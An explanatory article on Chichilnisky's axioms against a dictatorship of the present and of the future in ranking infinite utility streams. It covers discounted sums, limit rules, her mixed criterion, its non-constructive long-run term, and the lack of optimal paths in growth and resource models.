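# Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present and dictatorship of the future

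## Ranking endless generations, and the two ways one end can decide everything

A dictatorship of the present and a dictatorship of the future are two defects that a method of ranking the welfare of successive generations can have. Under a dictatorship of the present, the welfare of a finite number of early generations settles every strict preference between two possible histories, whatever happens to everyone later. Under a dictatorship of the future, the welfare of the generations after some date settles every strict preference, whatever happens to everyone earlier. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky defined both in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996) and proposed that an acceptable ranking must have neither.

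The definitions belong to a branch of welfare economics that treats the series of generations as endless. Chichilnisky assumes an infinite horizon because a finite one would make every decision depend on an unknown final date. She does not think humanity will last forever.

### Why equal weights break down

With a known number of generations, N, we can treat them equally by giving each a weight of 1/N and adding up their weighted welfare. As N grows, the weight shrinks towards zero, and for an endless series no equal weight works. A weight of zero gives every history a total of zero. Any positive weight, however small, gives an infinite total both to a world where everyone lives at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and to a world where everyone lives at 0.6, so the totals can't rank the second above the first. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational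 Equity with Extinction Discounting*, describe the same difficulty using a lottery. A judge who imagines an equal chance of being born as anyone can average over a finite population, but no equal-chance lottery exists over infinitely many generations.

Economists therefore compare utility streams, infinite lists with one number per generation for that generation's welfare, by other means, and each costs something.

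The usual method is a discounted sum, which multiplies each generation's utility by a weight that shrinks with time, with the weights chosen so that their total is finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they total 10. Every stream then has a finite score, so any two streams can be compared. But discounting gives later generations less weight. Nakamura (2025) points out in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* that at a discount of 1% per period, a unit of welfare 100 periods away counts for about 37% of a unit today. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

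A long-run average avoids the inequality. It is the limit of the average over the first T generations as T grows without end. If a stream settles down to a limit, its long-run average equals that limit. Some streams never settle, and a few of those have no long-run average. For example, if one generation lives at level 1, the next two at 0, the next four at 1, the next eight at 0, and so on with each block twice as long as the last, the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The lim inf, roughly the lowest level that a stream keeps coming back to, is a cruder rule that always gives a value.

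The overtaking criterion compares undiscounted running totals. It ranks stream A above stream B if A's total stays ahead from some generation onwards. It can't rank two streams if the lead keeps switching between them. For example, take a stream that runs 1, then 0, 0, then 1, 1, 1, then four 0s, and so on, and compare it with the same stream with the 1s and 0s swapped. At the ends of successive blocks, the first stream's lead is 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, and so on, alternating in sign forever.

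Chichilnisky wanted a criterion without that last gap. She prepared her paper for a seminar on the reconsideration of values that Kenneth Arrow organised at Stanford in July 1993. Six years earlier, the United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland had described sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising those of the future. The economist Robert Solow had complained that discussion of the idea since then contained much emotion and little analysis. Chichilnisky responded by asking for a ranking as definite as the discounted sum. It had to be complete, in the sense of giving every stream a real number as its score. It also had to rank one stream above another if some generation is better off and none is worse off, a condition she calls sensitivity and most of the literature calls strong Pareto. She then added her two axioms, no dictatorship of the present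 and no dictatorship of the future.

Chichilnisky's example of discounting the far future needs correcting. She wrote that at 5% a year, the whole world's output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, so preventing the destruction of the earth at that date would be worth about as much as an apartment. World output in the mid-1990s was around 30 trillion dollars a year, and discounting that at 5% for 200 years gives about 1.7 billion dollars, several thousand times her figure. It would take roughly 380 years to fall to the price of an apartment. The corrected number is still small for a year of everything the world produces. However, it is a sum of money, and the discount rate on money usually includes an allowance for later people being richer. Her axioms concern the discounting of welfare itself, where no such allowance applies.

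### The two definitions

For a stream A and a generation K, the K-cutoff of A keeps A's utilities up to and including generation K and sets all later utilities to zero. The K-tail of A sets utilities to zero up to and including generation K and keeps A's utilities after that. Adding the K-cutoff of A to the K-tail of another stream C gives a stream that matches A through generation K and C afterwards. [A, K, C] denotes this combined stream, and W denotes the function that gives each stream its score.

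W is a dictatorship of the present if, for any two streams A and B:

> W(A) > W(B) exactly when there is a date N, depending on A and B, such that W[A, K, C] > W[B, K, D] for every K > N and for all streams C and D.

W is a dictatorship of the future if, for any two streams A and B:

> W(A) > W(B) exactly when there is a date N, depending on A and B, such that W[C, K, A] > W[D, K, B] for every K > N and all streams C and D.

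Under a dictatorship of the present, if history A ranks above history B, there is some date after which both histories can be changed in any way and A will still rank above B. Under a dictatorship of the future, A still ranks above B however the beginnings of the two histories are changed.

Chichilnisky defines "the present" as the collection of all cutoffs of all streams, so it has no fixed length and may cover ten generations or ten billion. The date N depends on the two streams being compared, and a different pair may need a much later one. For the dictatorship of the future, the date makes no difference. *What Is Sustainable Development?*, Chichilnisky's 1997 restatement, notes that "there is an N" can be replaced by "for any K" in that definition. This is because anyone free to change the first million generations is also free to change only the first ten.

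### Why a discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present

Let the discount factor be 0.9. Stream A gives 0.6 to generation 1 and 0.5 to every other generation, while stream B gives 0.5 to all. The discounted total is 5.1 for A and 5.0 for B, so A ranks higher.

The weights of all generations after generation K add up to 10 × 0.9^K, which limits how much those generations can affect the ranking. This sum is about 0.108 after generation 43, still enough to overturn a lead of 0.1, but about 0.097 after generation 44, which is not enough. In the worst case for A that the scale permits, every generation after the 44th has utility 0 under A and utility 1 under B. The totals are then about 5.052 for A and 5.048 for B. A still ranks higher because generation 1 has 0.1 more utility under A, even though infinitely many generations have the lowest possible utility under A and the highest under B.

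In general, suppose A's weighted total exceeds B's by d. The weights have a finite sum, so the weights after some generation K add up to less than half of d. Changing A after generation K cannot lower its total by as much as half of d, and changing B after K cannot raise its total by as much as half of d, so A still ranks above B.

The argument does not depend on the discount rate. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink proportionally less from each generation to the next, but their total is finite and the same verdict follows. A discount factor very close to 1 only increases the number of generations it takes to settle the ranking. With a factor of 0.999 and the same two streams, the first 9,206 generations decide it, which is about 230,000 years at twenty-five years each. Few people would call a planner with that discount factor short-sighted. The axiom against a dictatorship of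 the present tests whether a ranking gives the endless remainder of generations any weight that no finite stretch can override. It is therefore a poor test of whether a policy neglects our grandchildren, or even their descendants 10,000 years from now.

### A moving date, and a ceiling on welfare

The 1996 paper's verbal description of a dictatorship of the present is stronger than its formula. It says the function disregards everyone "from some generation on", which sounds like a fixed date. A discounted sum has no such date. Slightly raising the utility of generation 1,000, with everything else unchanged, raises the total, which is why the discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto. The wording has misled readers. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, defined the dictatorship by "some time T" after which changes do not matter, and a commenter objected that under a discount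 factor of one half every generation visibly matters. The post's author agreed that no single time exists and that it depends on the two streams being compared.

Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, give the two ideas separate names, without using Chichilnisky's vocabulary. A preference is N-blind if it treats any two streams that agree up to date N as tied, with the same N for all comparisons. An example is adding up the first N generations and ignoring the rest. A preference is eventually blind if each strict preference has its own date after which no improvement to the losing stream can reverse the result. One of their examples is the ranking that compares two streams generation by generation and lets the first difference decide. The date is then that of the first difference, which can occur at any generation.

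A discounted sum of bounded utilities is eventually blind but never N-blind. Chichilnisky's formal definition of dictatorship of the present requires only eventual blindness, because it lets the cutoff date depend on the pair of utility streams being compared. This makes the dictatorship somewhat milder than the word suggests. Every generation's utility counts in a discounted sum, but when one stream ranks above another, the generations after that pair's cutoff date cannot reverse the ranking, however many of them there are and however much they have at stake.

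That last clause holds only because of the ceiling at 1. Andrade and colleagues give an example without a ceiling, in which the weights halve each period and the streams are zero up to period k, then 2^(k+1) in every later period. However large k is, such a stream adds exactly 1 to the discounted total, because the gain grows as fast as the weights shrink. In the example with factor 0.9, A's lead of 0.1 is cancelled if everyone after generation 100 gains about 377 units under B, or if everyone after generation 200 gains about 14 million. Such gains are impossible on a scale that stops at 1. Without that limit, a discounted sum keeps only a weaker property, which Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis named myopia in 1981: any fixed improvement stops mattering if it is postponed long enough, but an improvement that grows with the delay may continue to matter however long it is postponed.

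Chichilnisky defends the ceiling on utilities by citing Arrow's argument that unbounded utilities lead to paradoxes of the St Petersburg kind, where a prospect can have as large a value as one likes. She adds that a preference has many numerical representations and that one may choose a bounded one. This second argument seems too quick. Compressing the scale doesn't affect how a single generation ranks its own options, but once a planner adds utilities across generations, it changes the sums and can change which stream ranks higher. The ceiling is therefore a substantive claim that there is a limit to how well a generation's life can go. Anyone who rejects it can keep discounting without imposing a dictatorship of the present, provided that the possible gains grow fast enough to keep pace with the discount.

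The main theorem of Andrade and colleagues concerns continuity, the requirement that small changes to a stream should not overturn strict rankings. Which changes count as small depends on the topology the modeller chooses. If the distance between two streams is the largest gap between them at any date, as in Chichilnisky's paper, then a unit gain is equally large whenever it comes. In the product topology, streams converge if they converge at each date separately, so the change made by a unit gain shrinks to nothing as the gain is moved further into the future. The theorem identifies the product topology as the finest one, within a standard class called locally convex topologies, in which every continuous preference is eventually blind. A modeller who adopts it for mathematical convenience therefore also takes a position on distant generations. Economists have used the product topology since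 1970 to prove that markets with endlessly many goods have an equilibrium.

### Why a limit rule is a dictatorship of the future

Stream E gives 0, the bottom of the scale, to each of the first million generations and 0.6 to everyone after them. Stream F gives 1 to each of the first million and 0.5 to everyone after. Any rule that scores a stream by its limit, its lim inf or its long-run average ranks E above F, because all three are 0.6 for E and 0.5 for F. The ranking stays the same if the million becomes a trillion or the zeros become any other numbers.

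The overtaking criterion also prefers E, because E's running total passes F's at generation 11 million. But it is not a dictatorship of the future. If E also ended at 0.5 forever, the criterion would prefer F, whose total would stay a million units ahead, all from the early generations. A limit rule would rank the two equally in that case.

### The verdicts on the older criteria

Chichilnisky calls a ranking a "sustainable preference" if it is complete, sensitive and neither kind of dictatorship. She shows, as part of her first theorem, that none of seven established criteria qualifies.

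| Criterion | A ranks above B when | Verdict | A case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | A's weighted total is larger | Dictatorship of the present | The 0.1 lead that outlasts everyone after generation 44 |
| Lim inf | The lowest level that A keeps returning to is higher | Dictatorship of the future | Streams E and F |
| Long-run average | A's average over long spans is higher | Dictatorship of the future, and incomplete | Streams E and F; streams with no average |
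| Ramsey | A's total shortfall from "bliss" (1 for everyone) is smaller | Incomplete | 0.6 forever and 0.5 forever both fall infinitely short |
| Overtaking | A's running total eventually stays ahead | Incomplete | Two totals that keep crossing |
| Rawlsian | A's worst-off generation is better off | Insensitive | 0.2 once and then 1 forever ties with 0.2 forever |
| Basic needs | Under A, every generation meets a set minimum from an earlier date | Insensitive | Gains above the minimum count for nothing |

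Chichilnisky is right that the long-run average cannot rank some pairs of streams, but her example works only for an unusual version of the criterion. She uses the mirror-image streams with blocks of one, two, three, four and so on. Under the ordinary definition, which always starts counting at generation 1, both streams average one half, so they tie. Her definition lets the span start anywhere, and far enough out, a span of any given length can fit entirely inside a block of 1s or a block of 0s. The doubling blocks described earlier give a pair that the ordinary average cannot rank.

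In the theorem, the two new axioms rule out only the discounted sum, the lim inf and the long-run average. The other criteria are excluded for older, more familiar reasons. Ramsey's criterion and overtaking leave some pairs unranked, and the Rawlsian and basic-needs rules fail strong Pareto. The paper therefore goes further than its theorem when it says at one point that the new axioms eliminate every criterion then in use.

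How much this matters depends on the value of completeness, which economists dispute. Chichilnisky argues on practical grounds that an incomplete criterion often leaves a planner unable to choose. Nakamura also keeps completeness, along with continuity, but weakens the Pareto requirement so that a stream has to rank higher only if it is better for every generation by some fixed margin. Others accept incompleteness, and *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, a 2024 survey by Marcus Pivato and Marc Fleurbaey, still includes overtaking rules. Part of these rules' appeal is that many of them satisfy finite anonymity, the requirement that swapping the utilities of two generations leaves the ranking unchanged. A discounted sum violates this requirement. Chichilnisky instead kept the discounted sum and added a long-run term of a kind that would be a dictatorship of the future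 on its own.

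## Chichilnisky's mixed criterion and what its long-run term is

The combined ranking gives a stream u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …) the score

> W(u) = θ × (λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …) + (1 − θ) × φ(u)

The λs are positive discount weights that sum to 1, θ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and φ is the long-run term. If a stream converges, φ equals its limit. Chichilnisky arrived at this mixed criterion by thinking about a finite series of N generations, where one can use declining weights and then add some extra weight to the last generation. An endless series has no last generation, so the long-run term takes its place.

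Each part alone is a dictatorship, yet the sum is neither kind. To see why, take again stream A, with 0.6 for generation 1 and 0.5 for everyone else, and stream B, with 0.5 for all. Both have the limit 0.5, so A ranks higher because of generation 1 alone. With a discount factor of 0.9 the scaled weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and at θ = 0.5 A's lead is 0.005. Now set everyone after generation K to 0 in A and to 1 in B. The long-run term gives B a lead of 0.5 however late K is, so no date makes A's lead safe, and W is not a dictatorship of the present. If we change the beginnings instead, with the first K generations at 0 in A and at 1 in B, B again comes out ahead. So W is not a dictatorship of the future either. (For θ very close to 1, a smaller advantage for generation 1 makes the same point.)

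Chichilnisky explains that the second term makes W sensitive to changes in the tails of streams. This doesn't quite distinguish W from a discounted sum, which is also sensitive to those changes. The two differ in the most that the generations after K can contribute, which shrinks towards zero as K grows under discounting but never falls below 1 − θ under the mixed criterion.

Theorem 1 of the 1996 paper states that rankings of this form exist and are sustainable preferences. They satisfy strong Pareto because every λ is positive and φ never falls when someone gains.

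### Depleting and conserving

Suppose a society can use a resource in two ways. Deplete gives 1 to each of the first 20 generations and 0 to everyone after them. Conserve gives 0.6 to every generation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted part is 0.878 for Deplete and 0.6 for Conserve, so discounting alone ranks Deplete higher. The long-run term is 0 for Deplete and 0.6 for Conserve. Under the mixed criterion, Deplete scores 0.878θ and Conserve scores 0.6, so Conserve ranks higher whenever θ is below about 0.68.

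The ranking also depends on how long depletion lasts. At θ = 0.65, Conserve ranks above 20 generations of depletion but below 25, so a planner can satisfy both axioms and still exhaust the resource. Conserve ranks above every finite period of depletion only if θ is 0.6 or lower.

Chichilnisky's example is a forest that an economy cannot do without. Unless people limit their cutting during the first N periods, the trees die out K periods later and utility is zero from then on. If people hold back, utility eventually stays above some positive minimum ε forever. For any discount factor there are values of N and K at which the discounted sum is highest on a path that destroys the forest, while a mixed criterion with enough long-run weight keeps it. The two best paths then differ by at least ε in every late period, so a series of plans that closes in on one cannot also close in on the other. Theorem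 3 makes the general claim: paths that approach the discounted optimum need not come near the sustainable one. (The formal proof contains a slip. As printed, high utility in the first N periods saves the forest, which makes the supposed discounted optimum unattainable. Swapping two inequalities repairs it.)

Chichilnisky concludes that the two optima can differ no matter how small the discount rate is. In her example, this holds only because N and K are allowed to change with the rate. For a given forest, a higher discount factor may be enough to make a pure discounter conserve too. In the 20-generation example, a factor of 0.956 or more is enough.

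*The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) has a variant that makes her case better. In one plan, n generations live at 0.1 while the forest grows a little, the next n live at 1 and use it up, and everyone later has 0. In the other, every generation lives at 0.25. If x is the discount factor raised to the power n, the first plan has a discounted value of 0.1 + 0.9x − x². This peaks at 0.3025 when x is 0.45, which is higher than the second plan's 0.25. A more patient planner picks a larger n to get back to the same x. With a discount factor of 0.9 the planner waits 8 generations before the felling starts, and with 0.999 about 800, but the forest disappears in both cases. Under the mixed criterion, the forest is kept if θ is below about 0.83.

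An ordinary price system is a list of dated prices with a finite total, so it has the same form as the discounted part of Chichilnisky's criterion and has no long-run term. She infers that a forest can be worth a great deal under her criterion while its present value in a market is close to zero.

### Why every linear ranking takes this form

Theorem 2 describes all sustainable preferences that meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity is again defined using the "sup norm", in which the distance between two streams is the largest gap between their utilities at any date. Lowering one remote generation's utility by 0.5 is therefore a larger change than lowering everyone's by 0.01.

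Independence means that the rate at which a planner trades one generation's utility against another's depends on which generations they are, not on how well off they are. Chichilnisky requires the score to be linear, so if we add two utility streams date by date, the score of the total is the sum of their scores. Each extra unit of a generation's consumption can still add less utility than the one before. But the planner can't give a generation extra weight for having low utility.

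The proof uses the ranking to assign a weight to each set of generations. A set's weight is the score of the stream that gives 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else. Because the score is linear, the weights of separate sets add up. Yosida and Hewitt proved in 1952 that any such weighting splits into two parts. The first is countably additive, which means that even an infinite set's weight is the sum of its members' weights. This part is therefore a discounted sum, though its weights need not shrink at a constant rate. The second part is purely finitely additive. It adds up over finitely many separate sets but gives every finite set weight zero, so it can give weight 1 to all generations together and zero to each one.

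W needs both parts to satisfy the two axioms. Without the purely finitely additive part, W would be a discounted sum and so a dictatorship of the present. Without the countably additive part, W would ignore any finite number of generations, which is a dictatorship of the future.

The same properties imply that φ equals the limit whenever a stream has one. If a stream converges to 0.6, it stays within 0.001 of 0.6 from some generation onwards. The earlier generations have no weight in φ, so φ is also within 0.001 of 0.6. The same argument works for any smaller margin, so φ must equal 0.6.

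### Streams that never settle

The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has no limit. To cover such cases, Chichilnisky's existence proof starts with the limit rule on convergent streams and uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to extend it to all bounded streams. The theorem guarantees that an extension exists, but there are many, and they give different values to some streams. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999), in *Intergenerational Choice*, describe a long-run term that depends only on even-numbered generations. It gives 1, 0, 1, 0, … a value of 0, while its counterpart for odd-numbered generations gives the same stream a value of 1. Adding either term to a discounted sum produces a criterion that satisfies both axioms.

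They give the numbering a disturbing interpretation, in which number 2i − 1 stands for the generation of year i if a huge meteorite has struck the earth, and 2i stands for the generation of that year if none has. The even-only term then gives no weight to how people live in the long run after a strike.

Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky prove that no long-run term can give some weight to every infinite group of generations. There are uncountably many infinite groups of which any two share only finitely many members. Finite overlaps have no weight, so the weights of any finite number of these groups add up to at most the total weight of one. No more than ten of the groups can have a weight of a tenth or more, no more than a hundred can have a weight of a hundredth or more, and so on, which leaves most of them with no weight at all. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky instead arrange events in a branching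 tree of possible histories and require only that the consequences of each event, taken together, have some weight. This gives weight to the consequences of the meteorite strike, because the strike starts its own branch. But in a single line of generations the requirement amounts to no dictatorship of the present, so the even-only term still satisfies it.

A different restriction is shift-invariance, which Khan and Stinchcombe (2023) use in their patient rankings in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*. It requires the long-run term to stay the same when the first generation is removed and everyone else moves forward one place. The alternating stream must then have a long-run value of one half, because the stream and its shifted copy add up to 1 for every generation. But shift-invariance doesn't single out one long-run term. Khan and Stinchcombe build two shift-invariant terms as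 limits of longer and longer finite histories. One gives all generations in a history equal weight. The other discounts them at a rate that falls to zero, but the histories lengthen so quickly that the later half of each gets almost no weight. They add a stronger equity condition to exclude the second term.

Even equal weighting within each history doesn't always determine a single long-run value. Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, considers the numbers that begin with the digit 1: 1, then 10 to 19, then 100 to 199, and so on. Their share of the first T numbers keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. A free ultrafilter can turn this share into a single value. It classifies every set of dates as either large or small in a consistent way, with all finite sets small, and the long-run value is the one that the running share stays close to on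 a large set of dates. Depending on the ultrafilter, this value can be anywhere from 1/9 to 5/9.

The choice of ultrafilter can reverse a decision. Suppose one stream gives 1 to the generations whose numbers begin with 1, and 0 to the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9 and θ = 0.5, it scores between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the ultrafilter. A constant stream of 0.3 scores 0.3, so it ranks above the first stream under some ultrafilters and below it under others.

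### Whether anyone can write the term down

The Hahn–Banach theorem in its general form and the existence of free ultrafilters both rely on the axiom of choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. Lauwers proved that any other way of obtaining a long-run term needs the axiom too.

The proof uses streams made of alternating blocks. Any infinite list of dates cuts time into blocks, which we can fill with 1s and 0s in turn. The list 1, 2, 4, 8, … produces the doubling blocks described earlier. Suppose a purely finitely additive long-run term exists, and call a list "high" if the term scores its block stream above one half. Removing the first date from a list swaps the 1s and 0s from there on, which turns a score of s into 1 − s. A high list thus contains an infinite list that isn't high, and a list that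 scores below one half contains a high one. A slightly longer argument covers scores of exactly one half. Every infinite list therefore has some infinite sublists that are high and some that aren't, which makes the collection of high lists a non-Ramsey set. Mathias showed in 1977 that the standard axioms of set theory without choice do not prove that such a set exists.

Under Theorem 2, every continuous, independent sustainable preference has a purely finitely additive term, so without the axiom of choice no one can prove that any such preference exists.

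Mathematicians routinely use the axiom of choice, and adding it to the other axioms of set theory introduces no new contradiction. Lauwers objects to its use here because the question is how to evaluate policies, and nobody can evaluate a policy with a criterion that nobody can specify. The objection seems right at least about completeness. Chichilnisky rejected the overtaking criterion because it leaves a pair of mirror-image streams unranked. A linear long-run term gives such a pair two scores that add up to 1, but the axioms don't determine whether they are 0.9 and 0.1 or the other way round. The mixed criterion does rank the pair, but a planner who wants to know which stream ranks higher must first choose the extension, and has no ethical reason to choose one over another.

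One reply is to consider only streams that converge. The formula is then fully explicit, and this is enough for the depletion examples above. Another is to use the lim inf as the long-run term. The appendix to the 1996 paper mistakenly lists the lim inf as a typical purely finitely additive function. A stream that gives 1 to even generations and 0 to odd ones has a lim inf of 0, as does the stream that gives 1 to odd generations and 0 to even ones, but the sum of the two streams has a lim inf of 1. Lauwers notes that the lim inf violates additivity but still fits Chichilnisky's approach.

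A discounted sum plus the lim inf is complete, continuous and explicit, it satisfies strong Pareto, and the argument with streams A and B shows that it is neither kind of dictatorship. It even meets the verbal version of independence, since changing the welfare of any two generations leaves the lim inf unchanged, so the lim inf doesn't affect the rate of exchange between them. It fails only the formal requirement of linearity. Theorem 1's claim that sustainable preferences exist therefore doesn't need the axiom of choice unless the preferences must have a linear score. Without linearity, though, the long-run value of helping the even generations depends on the odd ones. It is zero if the odd generations are at 0 and the full amount if they are at 1. Someone who cares most about the levels to which welfare keeps sinking might not mind that.

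Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, drops discounting and uses scores that are hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small ones. The ranking is complete and linear, satisfies the Pareto requirement, treats all generations equally, and is neither kind of dictatorship. It can also handle utilities that grow without limit. It isn't a sustainable preference in Chichilnisky's strict sense, because she requires real-valued scores. It also doesn't avoid the arbitrary choice, because the usual construction of the hyperreals also starts from a free ultrafilter, and each ultrafilter in some sense defines a different version of the numbers, as Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* explains.

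### What sets the weight

The two axioms require only that θ lie strictly between 0 and 1. A θ of 0.999999 satisfies them, although the long-run term then has a weight of one millionth. In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) reports that colleagues had complained about this. One of them, Charles Perrings, argued that an unknown weight made the criterion harder to apply. She answers that discounted utility also leaves its discount factor and utility function open, and then proposes a way to find the weight.

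Chichilnisky considers a planner who maximises the discounted sum of utilities but must keep long-run utility at or above a floor, such as the level at which a species just survives. She claims that this problem is equivalent to maximising a mixed criterion with no floor, and that the weight on the long run equals the marginal utility of the resource on a path that narrowly avoids extinction. She concludes that anyone who takes long-run physical limits into account must accept the two axioms.

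There is a sound idea in this. In many finite problems one can drop a constraint and put a price on violating it instead, and the right price leads to the same choice. Here the price would be the amount of discounted utility that the planner has to give up for a slightly higher floor. But the equivalence fails as a general claim. Consider three policies, again with a discount factor of 0.9, and a floor of 0.3:

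| Policy | First 20 generations | Everyone after | Discounted part | Long-run term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 1 | 0 | 0.878 | 0 |
| Scrape through | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.564 | 0.3 |
| Restore | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.549 | 0.9 |

The planner with the floor chooses Scrape through, which has the higher discounted sum of the two policies that meet the floor. Under the mixed criterion, Scrape through beats Deplete only if θ is below about 0.49 and beats Restore only if θ is above about 0.98, so no value of θ makes the planner choose it. Every long-run improvement counts under the mixed criterion, but improvements beyond the minimum don't count under the floor. Replacing a constraint with a weighted term in the objective works reliably when planners can blend policies and get intermediate results. They often can't when extinction is at stake, because a species either survives or doesn't.

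The proof has a gap at the corresponding place. It adds points at infinity to the series of dates and then treats the result as a finite list of N periods, the last of which represents infinity. But the Stone–Čech compactification it uses adds a separate point for every free ultrafilter. Ten years earlier, Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky had traced their impossibility result to the number of these ultrafilters, writing that "there are too many of them". The formula for the weight is also wrong as it stands. It takes the derivative of the discounted sum, which is linear in utilities, so the derivative is the same on every path, however close the path runs to extinction.

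One could repair the formula by using the shadow price of the floor, in problems where that price exists. But θ would then depend on the floor and the available policies. A planner who learned that the forest regrows faster than expected would have to revise θ, even though distant generations mattered no more or less than before. A criterion meant to rank all streams needs a weight that doesn't change with the options, so θ has to be an ethical judgement, as the discount factor is.

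## What happens when a planner tries to maximise it

In the depletion examples, the planner chose from two or three policies, so there was always a best one. A planner who sets the harvest for every generation chooses from infinitely many paths, and under the mixed criterion there is often no best path, whatever the value of θ.

Economists usually study the problem in a growth model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. A society owns a stock, such as machines or a forest, and divides the stock's output between consumption and additions to the stock. A larger stock yields more, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A planner who maximises a discounted sum builds the stock up, or runs it down, until the return on one more unit equals the discount rate.

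### The green golden rule

A planner who cares only about the long-run term looks for the highest utility that society can sustain forever. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1993) named this state the green golden rule. The older golden rule of economic growth is the highest sustainable level of consumption. The two rules differ when people value the stock itself, for instance when they enjoy a standing forest as well as its timber.

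One example is a forest that grows slowly when it is small and when it nears the land's carrying capacity. Utility is the logarithm of the harvest plus a multiple of the logarithm of the forest's size. If that multiple is 1 and a small forest grows by 10% a year, the largest steady harvest is 2.5% of capacity a year, from a forest at half capacity. The green golden rule keeps the forest at two thirds of capacity and harvests 2.2% a year, because people gain more from the extra trees than they lose in timber. A planner who discounts at 5% a year ends up with a forest at half capacity, and one who discounts at 1% with a forest at 63%.

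The green golden rule specifies only the long-run state. Many paths lead to that state, and the long-run term ranks them all equally, even though some are wasteful. Chichilnisky nevertheless connects the rule with equal treatment of generations. If a planner gives equal weight to a finite number of generations, the best plan uses up the stock at the very end, but it stays near the green golden rule for more of the time as the number of generations grows.

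### Why no path is best

Suppose a planner who only discounts has a forest that has settled at a size giving every generation a utility of 0.5. A larger forest would give 0.6 forever, but ten generations would get only 0.14 each while it grew. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sacrifice outweighs the later gains by about 2 units of utility, valued at the date when rebuilding starts. The planner will therefore never rebuild.

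Rebuilding also raises the long-run term by 0.1, and it does so whenever it starts. The cost, by contrast, shrinks with delay. Valued today, a cost of 2 falls to 0.24 if rebuilding starts after 20 generations and to 0.01 if it starts after 50. In the mixed criterion the discount weights sum to 1, so a cost of 2 counts as 0.2, and θ = 0.5 then halves both the cost and the long-run gain:

| Rebuilding starts | Discounted part | Long-run part | Change in score |
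|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| After 20 generations | −0.012 | +0.05 | +0.038 |
| After 50 generations | −0.0005 | +0.05 | +0.0495 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each postponement improves the score, which creeps towards +0.05 without reaching it. Postponing forever loses the whole gain.

In 1993 Beltratti and colleagues wrote that mild conditions would guarantee an optimal path. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Sustainable Use of Renewable Resources*, proved instead that no optimal path exists for a renewable resource and a constant discount rate. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, give a short proof of the same result for the Ramsey model. If consumption on a proposed path settles at the long-run level of the discounted optimum, the planner can improve on it by following the discounted optimum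 for long enough and then building a larger stock. If the path does anything else in the long run, the planner can improve on it by following the discounted optimum for long enough and then switching to the proposed path's long-run behaviour.

The mixed criterion is continuous in the sup norm, but a continuous score is guaranteed to have a maximum only on a compact set of paths, roughly one in which every infinite sequence of paths has a subsequence that converges to a path in the set. The forest paths don't form such a set in the sup norm. Starting after 50 generations is as far from never starting as starting after 20 is, because the largest gap is 0.36 in both cases. In the product topology, later and later starts do converge to never starting, but the score isn't continuous there. It stays near +0.05 along the sequence and drops to 0 at the limit, where the start never comes.

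This might be tolerable on its own, since a planner who starts after 50 generations gets 99% of the available gain, and few people would insist on the rest. A more serious problem arises once the 50 generations have passed.

### Plans that later generations abandon

Generation 51 inherits a plan to start rebuilding now. If it applies the same criterion, counting from itself, rebuilding at once changes the score by −0.05 and rebuilding after another 50 generations changes it by +0.0495. So it postpones, and its successors do the same. Every generation favours rebuilding the forest, but the forest is never rebuilt, which is the same outcome as if the long-run term had no weight.

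Economists call this time inconsistency. When generation 1 plans, generation 51 has a discount weight of about 0.0005. When generation 51 plans, its own weight is 0.1, almost 200 times as large, while the weight on the long run is still 1 − θ. A discounted sum with a constant rate avoids the problem because the weights on all remaining generations rise in the same proportion, so the best plan does not change. Ekeland, Long and Zhou point out in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations* (2015) that this property is peculiar to constant-rate discounting.

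Asheim and Ekeland connect the problem with a theorem by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv. If the members of a group discount at different rates, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator is time inconsistent. The mixed criterion in effect combines the preferences of a planner who discounts with those of one who does not.

Later generations would follow the plan if generation 1 could bind them, or if they all agreed to keep using weights counted from generation 1. But it is hard to see why generation 51 should accept weights that put it behind 50 generations who are already dead.

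### Cases with a best path

The result is different for a resource that can't regrow. In the simplest case, often called cake-eating, people get utility only from consuming a fixed stock. Consumption must then fall towards zero, so the long-run term is zero on every path and the discounted optimum is also best under the mixed criterion.

The long-run weight does matter if people also value what remains of such a stock, as in a model by Geoffrey Heal that Chichilnisky reports. For example, suppose a wilderness gives every generation 0.05 while it stands, and clearing it gives the first generation 1 and every later generation 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a discounting planner clears it, but a planner using the mixed criterion keeps it if θ is below 0.5. The problem with the forest doesn't arise here because nobody can clear the wilderness now and restore it later. In Heal's model, the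 mixed criterion leads to less consumption at the start and a larger permanent stock than discounting at the same rate.

Beltratti and colleagues include the value of the stock in their model of renewable resources, but still find no best path when the discount rate is constant. They show that one exists only if the discount rate falls to zero over time.

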